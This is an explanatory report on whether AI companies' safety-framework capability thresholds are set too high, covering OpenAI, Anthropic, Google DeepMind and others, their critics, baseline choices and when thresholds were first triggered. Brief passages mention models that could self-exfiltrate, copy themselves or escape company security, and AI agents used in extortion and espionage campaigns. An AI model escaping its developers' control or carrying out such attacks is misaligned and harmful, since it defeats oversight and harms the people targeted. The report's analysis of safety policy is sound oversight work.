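# Are AI companies' danger thresholds set too high for current models to trigger?

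## What are capability thresholds, and what are AI companies accused of?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Companies that build advanced AI set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that name the dangerous abilities they test for and state what they will do if a model has them. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards by making the model harder to misuse or steal, or else withhold it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework.

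The companies wrote these policies for themselves. They chose the thresholds and run most of the tests, and their own executives decide whether a model has reached a threshold. This leaves them open to the accusation that they set the thresholds far above anything their models could do, so that each new release would pass while the policy made the company look careful.

### How a threshold works

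A safety framework is a set of if-then promises made by an AI company. The company names an ability that could lead to severe harm and describes the level at which its ordinary precautions would no longer be enough. It tests each new model against that description. If the model has reached the level, the company applies safeguards it chose beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's second version, is a good example because it spells out who does what. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger; in biology, this means giving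 a novice real help in making a known weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger without ready precedent.

Before each major release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. Each test has a preset score, and a model that reaches it may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies or outside testing. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff must also report how the harm could occur in practice and how well the planned safeguards would prevent it. The group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

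A capability threshold is a claim about the world, such as that a novice can make a weapon with the model's help. Nobody can check that claim directly without running the project the policy exists to prevent, so the tests measure substitutes, such as whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work. OpenAI leaves the final finding to what it calls "holistic judgment". The framework requires very little below the High threshold. OpenAI has other rules for weaker models, but the safeguards in this policy begin when a model reaches High or, at the earliest, when it looks likely to, so the placement of that threshold determines most of what the framework does.

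### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. It advised Anthropic on the first such policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covered models that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as one that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered the models of the day, such as Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep itself running. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4 but promised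 to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four grades, Low, Medium, High and Critical, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. OpenAI planned to grade each model before and after adding safeguards, and the second grade would determine whether it could release the model or develop it further. OpenAI called its estimates of where the levels lay "speculative" and expected to keep refining them.

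Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes a set of Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each is the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in a severe harm. The company would use early warning tests to detect when a model was getting close to a level, and would then apply a plan of safeguards. It had not yet worked out which safeguards belonged to which level.

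Four days after that announcement, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Every signatory without a framework would publish one stating when a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the most extreme case, according to the UK government's press release, a signatory would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 nations that agreed to develop shared thresholds.

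Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve frameworks that existed that December. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. The Seoul promise therefore spread the practice unevenly, and a quarter of the companies with a framework had no capability threshold to judge as too high or too low.

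METR also quotes two sets of public rules that now cover thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they define thresholds for catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must describe tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. European regulators therefore ask for some headroom, meaning distance between what current models can do and the threshold.

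### What each level requires

In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework and dropped the Low and Medium capability levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work. It also stopped grading models a second time after adding safeguards. Under the new rules, OpenAI decides whether a model has a High or Critical capability and, if it does, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

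| Framework | Level | What the company undertakes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | ASL-2 | Train models to refuse harmful requests, publish model cards, test for signs of ASL-3 |
| | ASL-3 | Secure the model against theft by non-state attackers; release it only after thorough expert testing finds no risk of catastrophe |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Medium or below, after safeguards | May release the model |
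| | High, after safeguards | May develop the model further but not release it |
| | Critical, after safeguards | May not develop the model further |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | CCL | Form a response plan once early warning tests go off; no safeguards fixed in advance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Security controls during development; in most categories, safeguards before release |
| | Critical | Safeguards during development too, whether or not a release is planned |

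OpenAI's 2025 High level has different requirements in each category. In biology and chemistry, it requires security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release. In cybersecurity, OpenAI adds safeguards against the model acting against its operators, required before large-scale use inside the company. In AI self-improvement, High requires only security controls. For the Critical level, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be good enough, and it would "halt further development" until it had.

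### Four claims in one accusation

The complaint that companies set their thresholds too high usually combines four claims, about how high the thresholds are, how much they permit, how they appear, and what the companies intended. Each claim needs different evidence, and a reader can accept one while rejecting another.

A threshold is high at a given date if no existing model can do what it describes. Test results well short of the threshold would support the claim that it is high, and a single model at or over it would refute that claim. The date matters because a threshold that was far off in 2023 may be close or already passed by 2026. In the early period, the companies themselves conceded that their thresholds were high. Dragan and colleagues placed the risks in question "beyond the reach of present-day models". OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards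 at all, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks" in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Test scores alone cannot settle whether a threshold is *too* high. A critic has to point to a model, real or plausible, that stays under the threshold and is still dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

Permissiveness is the claim that every near-term release passes without the framework changing anything. The evidence is the release record, and one launch that a company delayed, restricted or fitted with new safeguards because of its framework would count against the claim. High thresholds make permissiveness likely but do not guarantee it, because a company may apply a threshold's safeguards once it can no longer show that a model is below it, even if it has not found that the model has crossed it (a precautionary designation). Low thresholds will also let every model through if the tests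 miss what the models can do, or if the promised safeguards are worded so loosely that existing practice already satisfies them. Passing every model is the right result if current models lack the dangerous capabilities.

The accusation about appearance is that a policy leads legislators, journalists or customers to think a company is more cautious than it is. Evidence for this has to come from those readers, such as a legislator who cites the frameworks as a reason not to legislate, or a news report that treats a conditional promise to pause as a restraint on the current product. The companies' own disclosures count against the accusation. On the first page of its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that the commitments "do not alter current uses of Claude", beyond safety practices it already followed. Someone who read that sentence would not conclude that the company had just restrained itself.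 But a promise to pause makes a better headline than a note on scope, so a candid document can still mislead most of the people who hear about it.

The accusation of intent is that a company set its threshold high so that its releases would pass. Proving this would mostly require internal evidence, such as drafts, messages and testimony from people who took part in the choice. A habit of raising thresholds whenever a model came near would be weaker evidence. Predictions made at the time also matter, and Anthropic's are evidence against intent. The company expected its ASL-3 commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and saw "a real risk that the next generation of models could qualify". A company that had deliberately set a threshold out of reach would have had little reason to publish a forecast that it would soon reach it. The forecast held up fairly well,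 since Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months later. This evidence applies to only one company and one threshold.

The dispute over intent is about why AI companies set their thresholds where they did. Showing that they did so deliberately proves little, because they are open about it. In a footnote to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI wrote of "choosing to set a high bar" so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Defenders also describe a deliberate choice when they argue that a threshold must sit above current models to give advance warning.

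A policy can have high thresholds, be permissive and look stricter than it is without any bad purpose behind it. A team that tries in good faith to describe abilities that could kill thousands of people will list severe ones. The models available at the time will lack those abilities and so will pass, and a hurried reader will mistake a long policy for a strict one. We would therefore expect an unbroken run of passing models from a cynical company and also from an honest one in the early years, so we can't use such a run to distinguish them.

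### Critics who argue from height

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has reviewed the companies' frameworks as they appeared, wrote in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) that Google DeepMind's thresholds "feel high". He thought six of the seven critical capability levels described abilities that would be a very big deal in ordinary terms, and that about four would matter for existential risk. But he would not call the thresholds too high, because that judgement depends on which safeguards a company ties to each level, and DeepMind had tied none. His main objection was that DeepMind had made no commitments, since it often wrote "aim" but never "commit".

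About OpenAI he was harsher. In a short survey at the end of the same post he called the thresholds in its beta framework "way too high". He gave no argument for this, and told readers that he was leaving out his justification and that others disagreed. Nor did he extend the verdict to the whole industry. He called Anthropic's policy "promising", though unfinished, and in the comments he described its ASL-3 as "reasonable". One commenter agreed about OpenAI but expected to think the same of Anthropic's higher levels once Anthropic had written them. Another moved from height to permissiveness: if abilities this advanced were only "Level 1" at DeepMind, the company would probably require no substantial new safeguards until a model had them. A DeepMind employee replied to the post that the company preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems first, as the science was young. (DeepMind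 has since gone some way towards the critics. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, report in a note of April 2026 that it has added a further set of levels, meant to catch less extreme risks sooner.)

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a line-by-line review of OpenAI's beta framework, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a threshold was too high. To count as High in cybersecurity, a model had to find and develop serious attacks, or carry them out from a detailed plan, without human intervention. Mowshowitz imagined a model that falls just short because it needs modest human input, but that lets a large number of people with ordinary skills carry out attacks that were previously beyond them. Under the framework, OpenAI could release this model. Mowshowitz thought it far from obvious that it should, and at the least wanted caution. Showing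 that a threshold is too high requires an example like this of a dangerous model that falls below it, though this one is hypothetical.

He objected that the Critical level would stop development too late, because a rule that applies only once a model is Critical allows the company to build a Critical model and then keep it. He wrote that the Critical thresholds "seem too high, if you get this wrong all could be lost". He was still "very happy" that the policy existed and found it better than he had expected, which suggests he did not consider it a sham.

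By April 2025 Stein-Perlman's view had become more mixed. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he judged the new High threshold for self-improvement "not too high", since models below it were not frightening in that respect. He found the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and was uneasy that it depended on automation, because AI might "massively boost humans" well before it automated anything. Mowshowitz had found much the same gap in the beta. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded "extremely high" to Stein-Perlman. He could not say how high the biology threshold was, because OpenAI had not made clear whether a model had to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

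### Critics who argue from something else

That last complaint, about vagueness, is the more common one. It differs from the complaint that thresholds are too high, because a vague threshold is neither high nor low until the company interprets it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a set of first notes on the beta, Stein-Perlman calls the document "clearly underspecified", with tests that were only illustrative. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) compares Anthropic's policy with British government guidance and includes "verifiable risk thresholds" among its top recommendations.

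The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, reviewed the first two frameworks in early 2024. Its paper *Scaling AI Safely* concluded that the policies did more good than harm and deserved encouragement, but were "underspecified" and "insufficiently conservative". The second criticism was about the safeguards, not the height of the thresholds. Anthropic's ASL-3, for instance, required security that would probably stop thieves without state backing and would make theft expensive for those with it. The Federation wanted security that would probably stop anyone.

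The Federation's criticism of OpenAI is closer to a complaint that the threshold was too high. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached Critical, it would add safeguards until the remaining risk was back at High. But one mark of a Critical model was the ability to "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company's control. The Federation pointed out that other safeguards no longer work once a model can do that, and it would have forbidden OpenAI to train or keep a model that came close. Like Mowshowitz, it objected to where the threshold was set because the response would come too late to help.

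The Federation of American Scientists warned that developers could weaken the case for regulation "by appearing safety-conscious", and that policymakers might then rely too heavily on companies to regulate themselves. The Federation did not report that this had happened, and it also described the companies' commitments as "costly signals" that they were serious.

Some critics go further and accuse companies of safety-washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing" for safety talk that covers for business as usual. In debates over responsible scaling policies, critics who use the term argue that such a policy assumes a company can manage the risks of ever larger models, and leaves its own staff and trustees to judge when the risk has grown too great. This objection doesn't depend on how high the thresholds are.

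*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a 2023 critique, is the most developed case of this sort. It argues that the format "allows overselling while underdelivering". The reasoning comes from older industries such as nuclear power, where an operator first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability, and then has to show that it stays below that figure. The AI frameworks contain no such figure. METR's example of a limit was a model that would make most people with a life-science degree about as good at developing bioweapons as specialists with doctorates. Without a stated tolerance for risk, the critique argues, there is no way to tell whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only a tenth of them.

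One passage of the critique does bear on whether thresholds are too high. Forecasters and researchers its author consulted put the yearly chance of human extinction from an ASL-3 system at several percent, in some cases up to 5%. If those estimates were even roughly right, the threshold that Anthropic treated as the start of serious precautions was already far too high. However, the figures come from an informal poll of acquaintances, and are better evidence of how alarmed those people were than of where a threshold belongs.

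*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, comes closest to alleging a motive. It is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. The three reviewed five companies' frameworks and concluded that the companies "systematically communicate in ways that hide the hard problems". The gaps they identified were missing probabilities, tests that can show an ability but not its absence, and unwarranted faith in future safeguards; they did not list thresholds set out of reach. They suspected that the gaps were not accidental. An honest estimate of total risk, they argued, would frighten investors and prompt policymakers to ask whether such companies should exist, so the companies face strong pressure to avoid making one. This explanation does not require deliberate design. Collman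 and colleagues wrote of "people under intense pressure", and pressure can push many small decisions in the same direction without anyone planning the result.

Stein-Perlman has explicitly accused OpenAI of bad faith. In his post on the 2025 rewrite, he wrote that the company drops its promises when convenient and "deceives both its employees and external observers" about how much it prioritizes safety. He made this remark in parentheses, as context about OpenAI's general conduct, and did not use it to explain why the company set its thresholds where it did. In the same post, he concluded that one of those thresholds was not too high.

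## How far above existing models were the thresholds set?

The first thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic were far enough above existing models that it took between a year and a half and three years for a model to trigger them. OpenAI published its beta framework in December 2023 and first treated a model as High in biology 19 months later. High in cybersecurity took 26 months, and High in AI self-improvement took 35. OpenAI has not yet placed a released model at Critical in biology or self-improvement. The thresholds in its April 2025 version were closer to existing models, and one applied to a new model within three months.

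How long it takes for a model to reach a threshold depends on how fast models improve as well as on how high the company set it. The threshold's wording is more direct evidence of how demanding it is, because it shows what a model can do without reaching it.

### Biology

Most companies' biology thresholds are about someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a known weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares the wording of six companies' thresholds. The Forum, an industry body to which all six belong, found slight variations on one idea, which it called "non-expert uplift". Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using a model. A model reaches the shared threshold if it significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources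 they could use.

OpenAI's beta framework (2023) defined four levels of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. A Low model was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave real help to experts. A High model let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, create a CBRN threat, or let an expert develop a new kind of threat. A model was Critical if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, helped anyone at all make a known one, or could carry out the whole engineering process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

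The April 2025 version kept the novice criterion, but OpenAI removed from High the criterion about experts creating a new threat, and from Critical the one about "anyone". Both changes made the thresholds harder to reach. For example, a model that helped specialists devise a mild new pathogen but didn't help students would have been High in 2023 and below High in 2025. OpenAI had given a good reason for including that case, since it regarded even a weak novel threat as an early sign of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences might not exist.

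Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the comparison is between attackers with full access to the model and attackers with the online resources of 2023. Both have funding and up to a year, and neither starts with specialist knowledge. The higher CBRN-4 threshold covers substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Google DeepMind's second framework described significant help to a "low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols, leading to a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties. Its third, as quoted by METR, refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale".

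Meta bases its thresholds on outcomes. In one of its scenarios, small groups with low or moderate skill can "consistently execute" complex laboratory protocols, and in others, well-resourced experts produce or improve a high-impact agent. xAI relies on numerical test scores. A score leaves less room for argument over what counts as "significant" help, but it is only useful if it reflects how dangerous the model is.

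The same level name can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft puts help for a person with a science education at High and reserves Critical for help to a low-skilled person, while OpenAI's High already covers help for a "novice" with a basic technical background. The companies also do not say how much help is significant, meaningful or material. The Forum acknowledged that developers have to use their own judgement on this, so two companies with identical wording could still set different thresholds.

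OpenAI's 2025 biology threshold does not seem to have been out of reach for its models. A year after Anthropic had judged Claude 2 too unreliable to help an attacker much, OpenAI rated o1-preview, its first reasoning model, as Medium in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI considered models like deep research, its tool for long online investigations, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. So when OpenAI rewrote its framework that April, it kept a biology threshold that it already believed its models were about to reach. In the framework, OpenAI also warned that its systems would soon be able to pose a real danger of severe harm.

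The biology thresholds are still high in another respect, because they describe a finished weapon rather than the skills needed to make one. A company could have set the threshold at one of those skills, such as diagnosing a failed experiment better than most virologists. Models passed that point some time ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. On the same questions, 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%. OpenAI nevertheless treated Astra as High in biology only as a precaution, and wrote that laboratory studies might still change that conclusion.

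There is a good argument for thresholds that require the whole task. The Frontier Model Forum points out that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as finding a laboratory and acquiring dangerous materials. If so, a threshold set at the level of exam questions would impose costly safeguards on models that don't change what a novice can do in practice. But when a threshold requires the whole task, a model can outperform specialists on many of the steps and still not clearly have crossed it. Amazon's wording goes furthest in requiring the whole task, because its non-expert must be able to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon.

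### Cybersecurity and the requirement of autonomy

In cybersecurity, how high a threshold is depends mostly on how much the model has to do alone. In 2023 OpenAI rated a model Medium if it made skilled attackers more productive, for instance by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. To be rated High, a model had to develop high-value exploits without human intervention, and they had to work against targets with strong defences. An exploit is a method of using a software flaw to break in. OpenAI's example was an attack that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything.

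This left a very wide middle band, which included Mowshowitz's hypothetical dangerous model. A model could make attackers five or ten times as productive and still be Medium if it occasionally needed human help. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar cases that have since occurred, both uncovered by Anthropic's investigators in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Even the second case would not meet a strict requirement of no human intervention, because people still did the other 10–20%.

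Whether this makes the threshold too high depends on which harms a framework is meant to prevent. The ransom demands in the first case ran up to $500,000, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. People who want safety frameworks to prevent large-scale crime will find the 2023 threshold far too high, but those who want them only for catastrophes can answer that neither case was a catastrophe and that companies have ordinary misuse rules for lesser harms.

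OpenAI lowered the cybersecurity thresholds in April 2025. Under the new wording, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI gives two examples: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The targets no longer have to be fully hardened, and the exploits no longer have to be high-value. Because the word "including" introduces the examples, a model that removes a bottleneck while working with people could also qualify, although OpenAI does not say so.

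The Critical threshold came down further. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could find and exploit zero-days (flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) "across all software projects". No company could have confirmed that, because no one can test a model on all software. The 2025 wording is "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under an alternative condition, which did not change, a model also counts as Critical if it can devise and execute a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

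Other companies vary in how much autonomy they ask for, as the tables compiled by Jackson and colleagues show:

- Anthropic's policy describes an ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, which would cover a model that only assists. The policy attaches no risk level to it.
- Google DeepMind's Cyber Uplift Level 1 requires enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale, and leaves open who does the work.
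- Amazon requires a model to help someone with undergraduate-level knowledge discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation.
- Magic, a smaller coding company, uses numbers. One of its conditions is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure.
- Meta requires complete automation. In its first scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals or ransoms its data, for much less than the black-market price or in a short time.
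- xAI has no cybersecurity threshold and uses what it calls a "basic refusal policy".

Meta's framework also shows how far an end-to-end outcome can be from the skills behind it. Beside the corporate break-in, Meta lists the enabling capability of reliably solving complex hacking puzzles at a professional level. A model could have that ability and still fail to get through a defended network, where it has to move between machines undetected. Meta set its threshold at the break-in, so it would trigger later than one set at the puzzles.

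xAI is a reminder that a low or missing threshold is not the same thing as caution. Nobody can accuse xAI of setting its cybersecurity threshold too high, but no level of hacking ability would trigger stronger safeguards under its policy either.

### Automated AI research

The third common danger is that AI systems will speed up AI development. For this danger, OpenAI replaced its definition altogether. In the beta, the category was "model autonomy", and a model counted as High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a working codebase that amounted to a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example was a single code contribution that trained a new model to be better at editing code.

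Since April 2025, a model has counted as High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This looks like a higher threshold than the earlier one, since a model could write one valuable contribution long before it was worth an extra engineer to every researcher. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which was still below the score OpenAI had chosen as a sign of High.

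OpenAI also changed its Critical threshold. In 2023 it covered a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild, one that could escape OpenAI's security, or one that could do AI research with full autonomy. The first two no longer have a threshold of their own, because OpenAI moved that kind of autonomy to a list of subjects for further research. The threshold now covers only full automation of AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either of two signs. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a jump as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this second sign a "lagging indicator". Progress would have been running at five times the 2024 pace for months before the company could confirm it.

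Anthropic has used a lower multiple. Until early 2026 it had two thresholds, one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration in the field. In its February 2026 policy rewrite, it described compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, not researchers' productivity. The distinction affects how high the threshold is, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take, so researchers might become twice as productive well before the field moves twice as fast.

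By February 2026, Anthropic's models were close to its earlier threshold. The company judged that month that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Google DeepMind also has thresholds for machine-learning research, which METR groups with the other companies' thresholds for automating research at the level of human experts.

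### The baseline problem

Companies measure uplift against a baseline, so its size depends on the baseline they choose. Under many frameworks, they aim to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. If the baseline includes models released last month, the threshold rises with every release.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a threshold applies when a model raises a novice group's chance of making a weapon by at least ten percentage points. With tools from 2021, the group has a 2% chance, and each new model adds four points.

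| | Chance of success | Gain over 2021 tools | Gain over the best option already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model B | 10% | 8 points | 4 points |
| Model C | 14% | 12 points | 4 points |
| Model D | 18% | 16 points | 4 points |

With the 2021 baseline, the threshold is 12% for every model, and Model C triggers it. With the moving baseline, the threshold rises from 12% for Model A to 16% for Model B, 20% for Model C and 24% for Model D. No model reaches its moving threshold, even though the danger has grown ninefold.

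The Frontier Model Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem and notes that a fixed baseline year avoids it. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as its baseline. Anthropic's uses the online resources of 2023, and Google DeepMind's newer one uses a world without generative AI. So these companies avoided the most obvious way of making a threshold impossible to reach. Amazon instead compares its models with whatever research and tools are publicly available.

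There are reasons to use a moving baseline. If Model C is already free to download, withholding Model D will not prevent many attacks, so a company that looks only at its own effect on the world will see little reason to hold it back. The Forum also worried that a baseline fixed to one year might become too inflexible as the surrounding risk changes, and it left the choice of baseline open. But if every company looks only at its own effect, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and no company ever finds that its own model added much risk.

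Meta's framework contains the strongest version of the test. As METR quotes it, Meta bases its thresholds on how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. This could mean comparing frontier AI as a whole with everything else, in which case the baseline is a world without such systems and the threshold is no higher than Google DeepMind's. It could also mean comparing one model with all the alternatives, in which case a rival's equally capable model would keep Meta's below the threshold, however dangerous both are. The Forum lists Meta among the companies that compare their models with currently available tools, which favours the second reading. The uniqueness test matters most for Meta's top level, where the company would stop development if it could not reduce the risk. Its lower levels depend on how much uplift a model gives.

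OpenAI lets competitors' releases affect its safeguards rather than its biology threshold, which stays fixed to a 2021 baseline. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. A model would still trigger the threshold in that case, but the safeguards required might be weaker.

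### Time to first trigger

The table below shows the number of months from publication until a company first treated a model as having reached a threshold. In the 2025 entries, companies did so as a precaution.

| Threshold | First triggered | Months since first framework | Months since April 2025 version | How the definition changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | May 2025 | 20 | – | Broad misuse test of 2023 replaced by specific thresholds, including one for weapons, in October 2024 |
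| OpenAI, High biology | July 2025 | 19 | 3 | Narrowed in April 2025; baseline fixed at 2021 |
| OpenAI, High cybersecurity | February 2026 | 26 | 10 | Lowered in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical cybersecurity | September 2026 | 33 | 17 | One of two conditions lowered in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, High AI self-improvement | November 2026 | 35 | 19 | Replaced in April 2025 |

All five definitions changed between the first framework and the first trigger, so the longer counts do not measure the distance to a single fixed point. For cybersecurity, they probably understate how high the original thresholds were. When OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, its *Path to Astra* (2026) restated the two conditions of April 2025 almost word for word and described expert-led tests involving a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Such evidence can support a claim about many critical systems,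 but not one about "all software projects", as the original wording required. Astra might still have qualified under the condition that never changed.

For self-improvement, the count from 2023 may instead be too long. The 2023 definition required only a significant contribution to OpenAI's own research code, and a model may well have managed that before November 2026. The shorter counts, which start in April 2025, are more reliable and range from 3 to 19 months.

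These dates are approximate, because a precautionary designation may come well before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the firm finding followed on September 1. In biology, OpenAI was still calling its High rating precautionary in September 2026, fourteen months after it first applied one. The November date for self-improvement is for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI described as the first model at that level that it was deploying *externally* (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). A model used only inside the company could have reached that level earlier.

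Even exact dates would not settle how high the thresholds were, because the time models take to reach a threshold also depends on how fast they improve. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that advances in reasoning were letting it build and release better models more often than ever, so models may have improved more in the ten months after that date than in the ten months before it. The short waits do rule out the claim that the companies set these thresholds so high that no model would meet them for many years. They do not show that the thresholds were low, or that the models released in the meantime were safe.

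A table of triggered thresholds also leaves out the highest ones. OpenAI has had a Critical level for biology and one for automated AI research since December 2023, and in almost three years it has not said that any released model reached either. The GPT-6 Astra system card gives some idea of the remaining headroom in biology. OpenAI ran four tests of biological design and prediction, each with a preset score that would suggest a Critical model:

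| Test | Astra's best result | Preset score for Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting which bat coronaviruses enter which animals' cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predicting how a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra came fairly close to the preset score on the first test and fell well short on the others. On the first test, it did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. OpenAI called the preset scores preliminary and said they were difficult to set. It drew on a survey of 14 outside experts for three of the four. For GPT-6.2 in November, the company again rated biology High rather than Critical. Mowshowitz thought this was probably right but was not confident.

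## Does the need for advance warning justify setting thresholds high?

The need for advance warning only partly justifies high thresholds. A company that writes a threshold before any model is dangerous has to set it above existing models, and this does no harm if the company starts preparing well before a model reaches it. But advance warning depends on what the company does while its models are still below the threshold, and most companies' frameworks were vague about that in 2025.

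### The case for headroom

The fullest defence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and then privately encouraged companies to adopt them. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he defends the if-then promises on which the frameworks rest. He calls the capability that triggers the safeguards a tripwire. His main example is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

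If the tripwire marks the point where severe harm becomes possible, every harmless model should fall below it. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that even the best models were not close to it. If he was right, the fact that models released at the time stayed below it is not evidence that it was set too high.

The safeguards Karnofsky has in mind are also slow to build. In 2024, nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything. A company would also need security good enough to stop determined thieves, because anyone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could undo its refusals. Karnofsky suggests that a company forecast when its models will reach the tripwire and staff its teams to be ready by then. Anthropic reported doing something like this, saying that its security and safety teams had to "greatly ramp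 up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time.

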